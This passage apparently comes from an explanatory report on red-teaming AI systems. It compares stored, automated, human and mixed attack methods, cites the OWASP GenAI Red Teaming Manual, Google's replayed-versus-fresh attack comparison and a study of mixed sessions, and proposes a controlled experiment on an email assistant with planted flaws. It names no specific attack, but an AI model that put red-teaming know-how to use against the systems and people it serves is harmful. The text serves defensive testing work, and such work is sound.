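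Written guidance increasingly recommends combining these methods. OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides a test into eight phases, from planning to fixing the flaws, and emphasises findings that others can reproduce. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft released in July. It advised teams to report measures such as success within several attempts, write a detection rule for each confirmed attack, and add the attack to the automated tests that run whenever the software changes. The advice is sensible, but a manual can't show how many flaws the process would catch.

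None of these accounts measures whether a combined programme finds more than any one method would with the same budget. The closest evidence is Google's comparison of replayed and fresh attacks. Each did better against some defences, which supports using both, but people took no part in it. Mulla and colleagues compared manual, automated and mixed sessions, but users chose their own methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the differences.

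In a direct test, several teams would get identical copies of the email assistant, with the same planted flaws and the same budget. Some would use only stored attacks, some only automated search, some only human testers, and the rest a mixture. The researchers would count the planted flaws each team found, then patch each copy according to its team's findings and have new attackers try to break it. The attacks on the patched copies matter most, because a team could find many flaws and still miss the one easiest for a real attacker to exploit.

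Until someone runs such a test, most of the evidence will come from developers assessing their own systems or companies assessing their own tools. They have the best access to the systems but choose what to publish. Google published a result of 94.6% against its newly trained model, which makes its account more credible than one that reported only successes. Outsiders still can't repeat Google's test exactly without the same attackers, conversations and version of Gemini.
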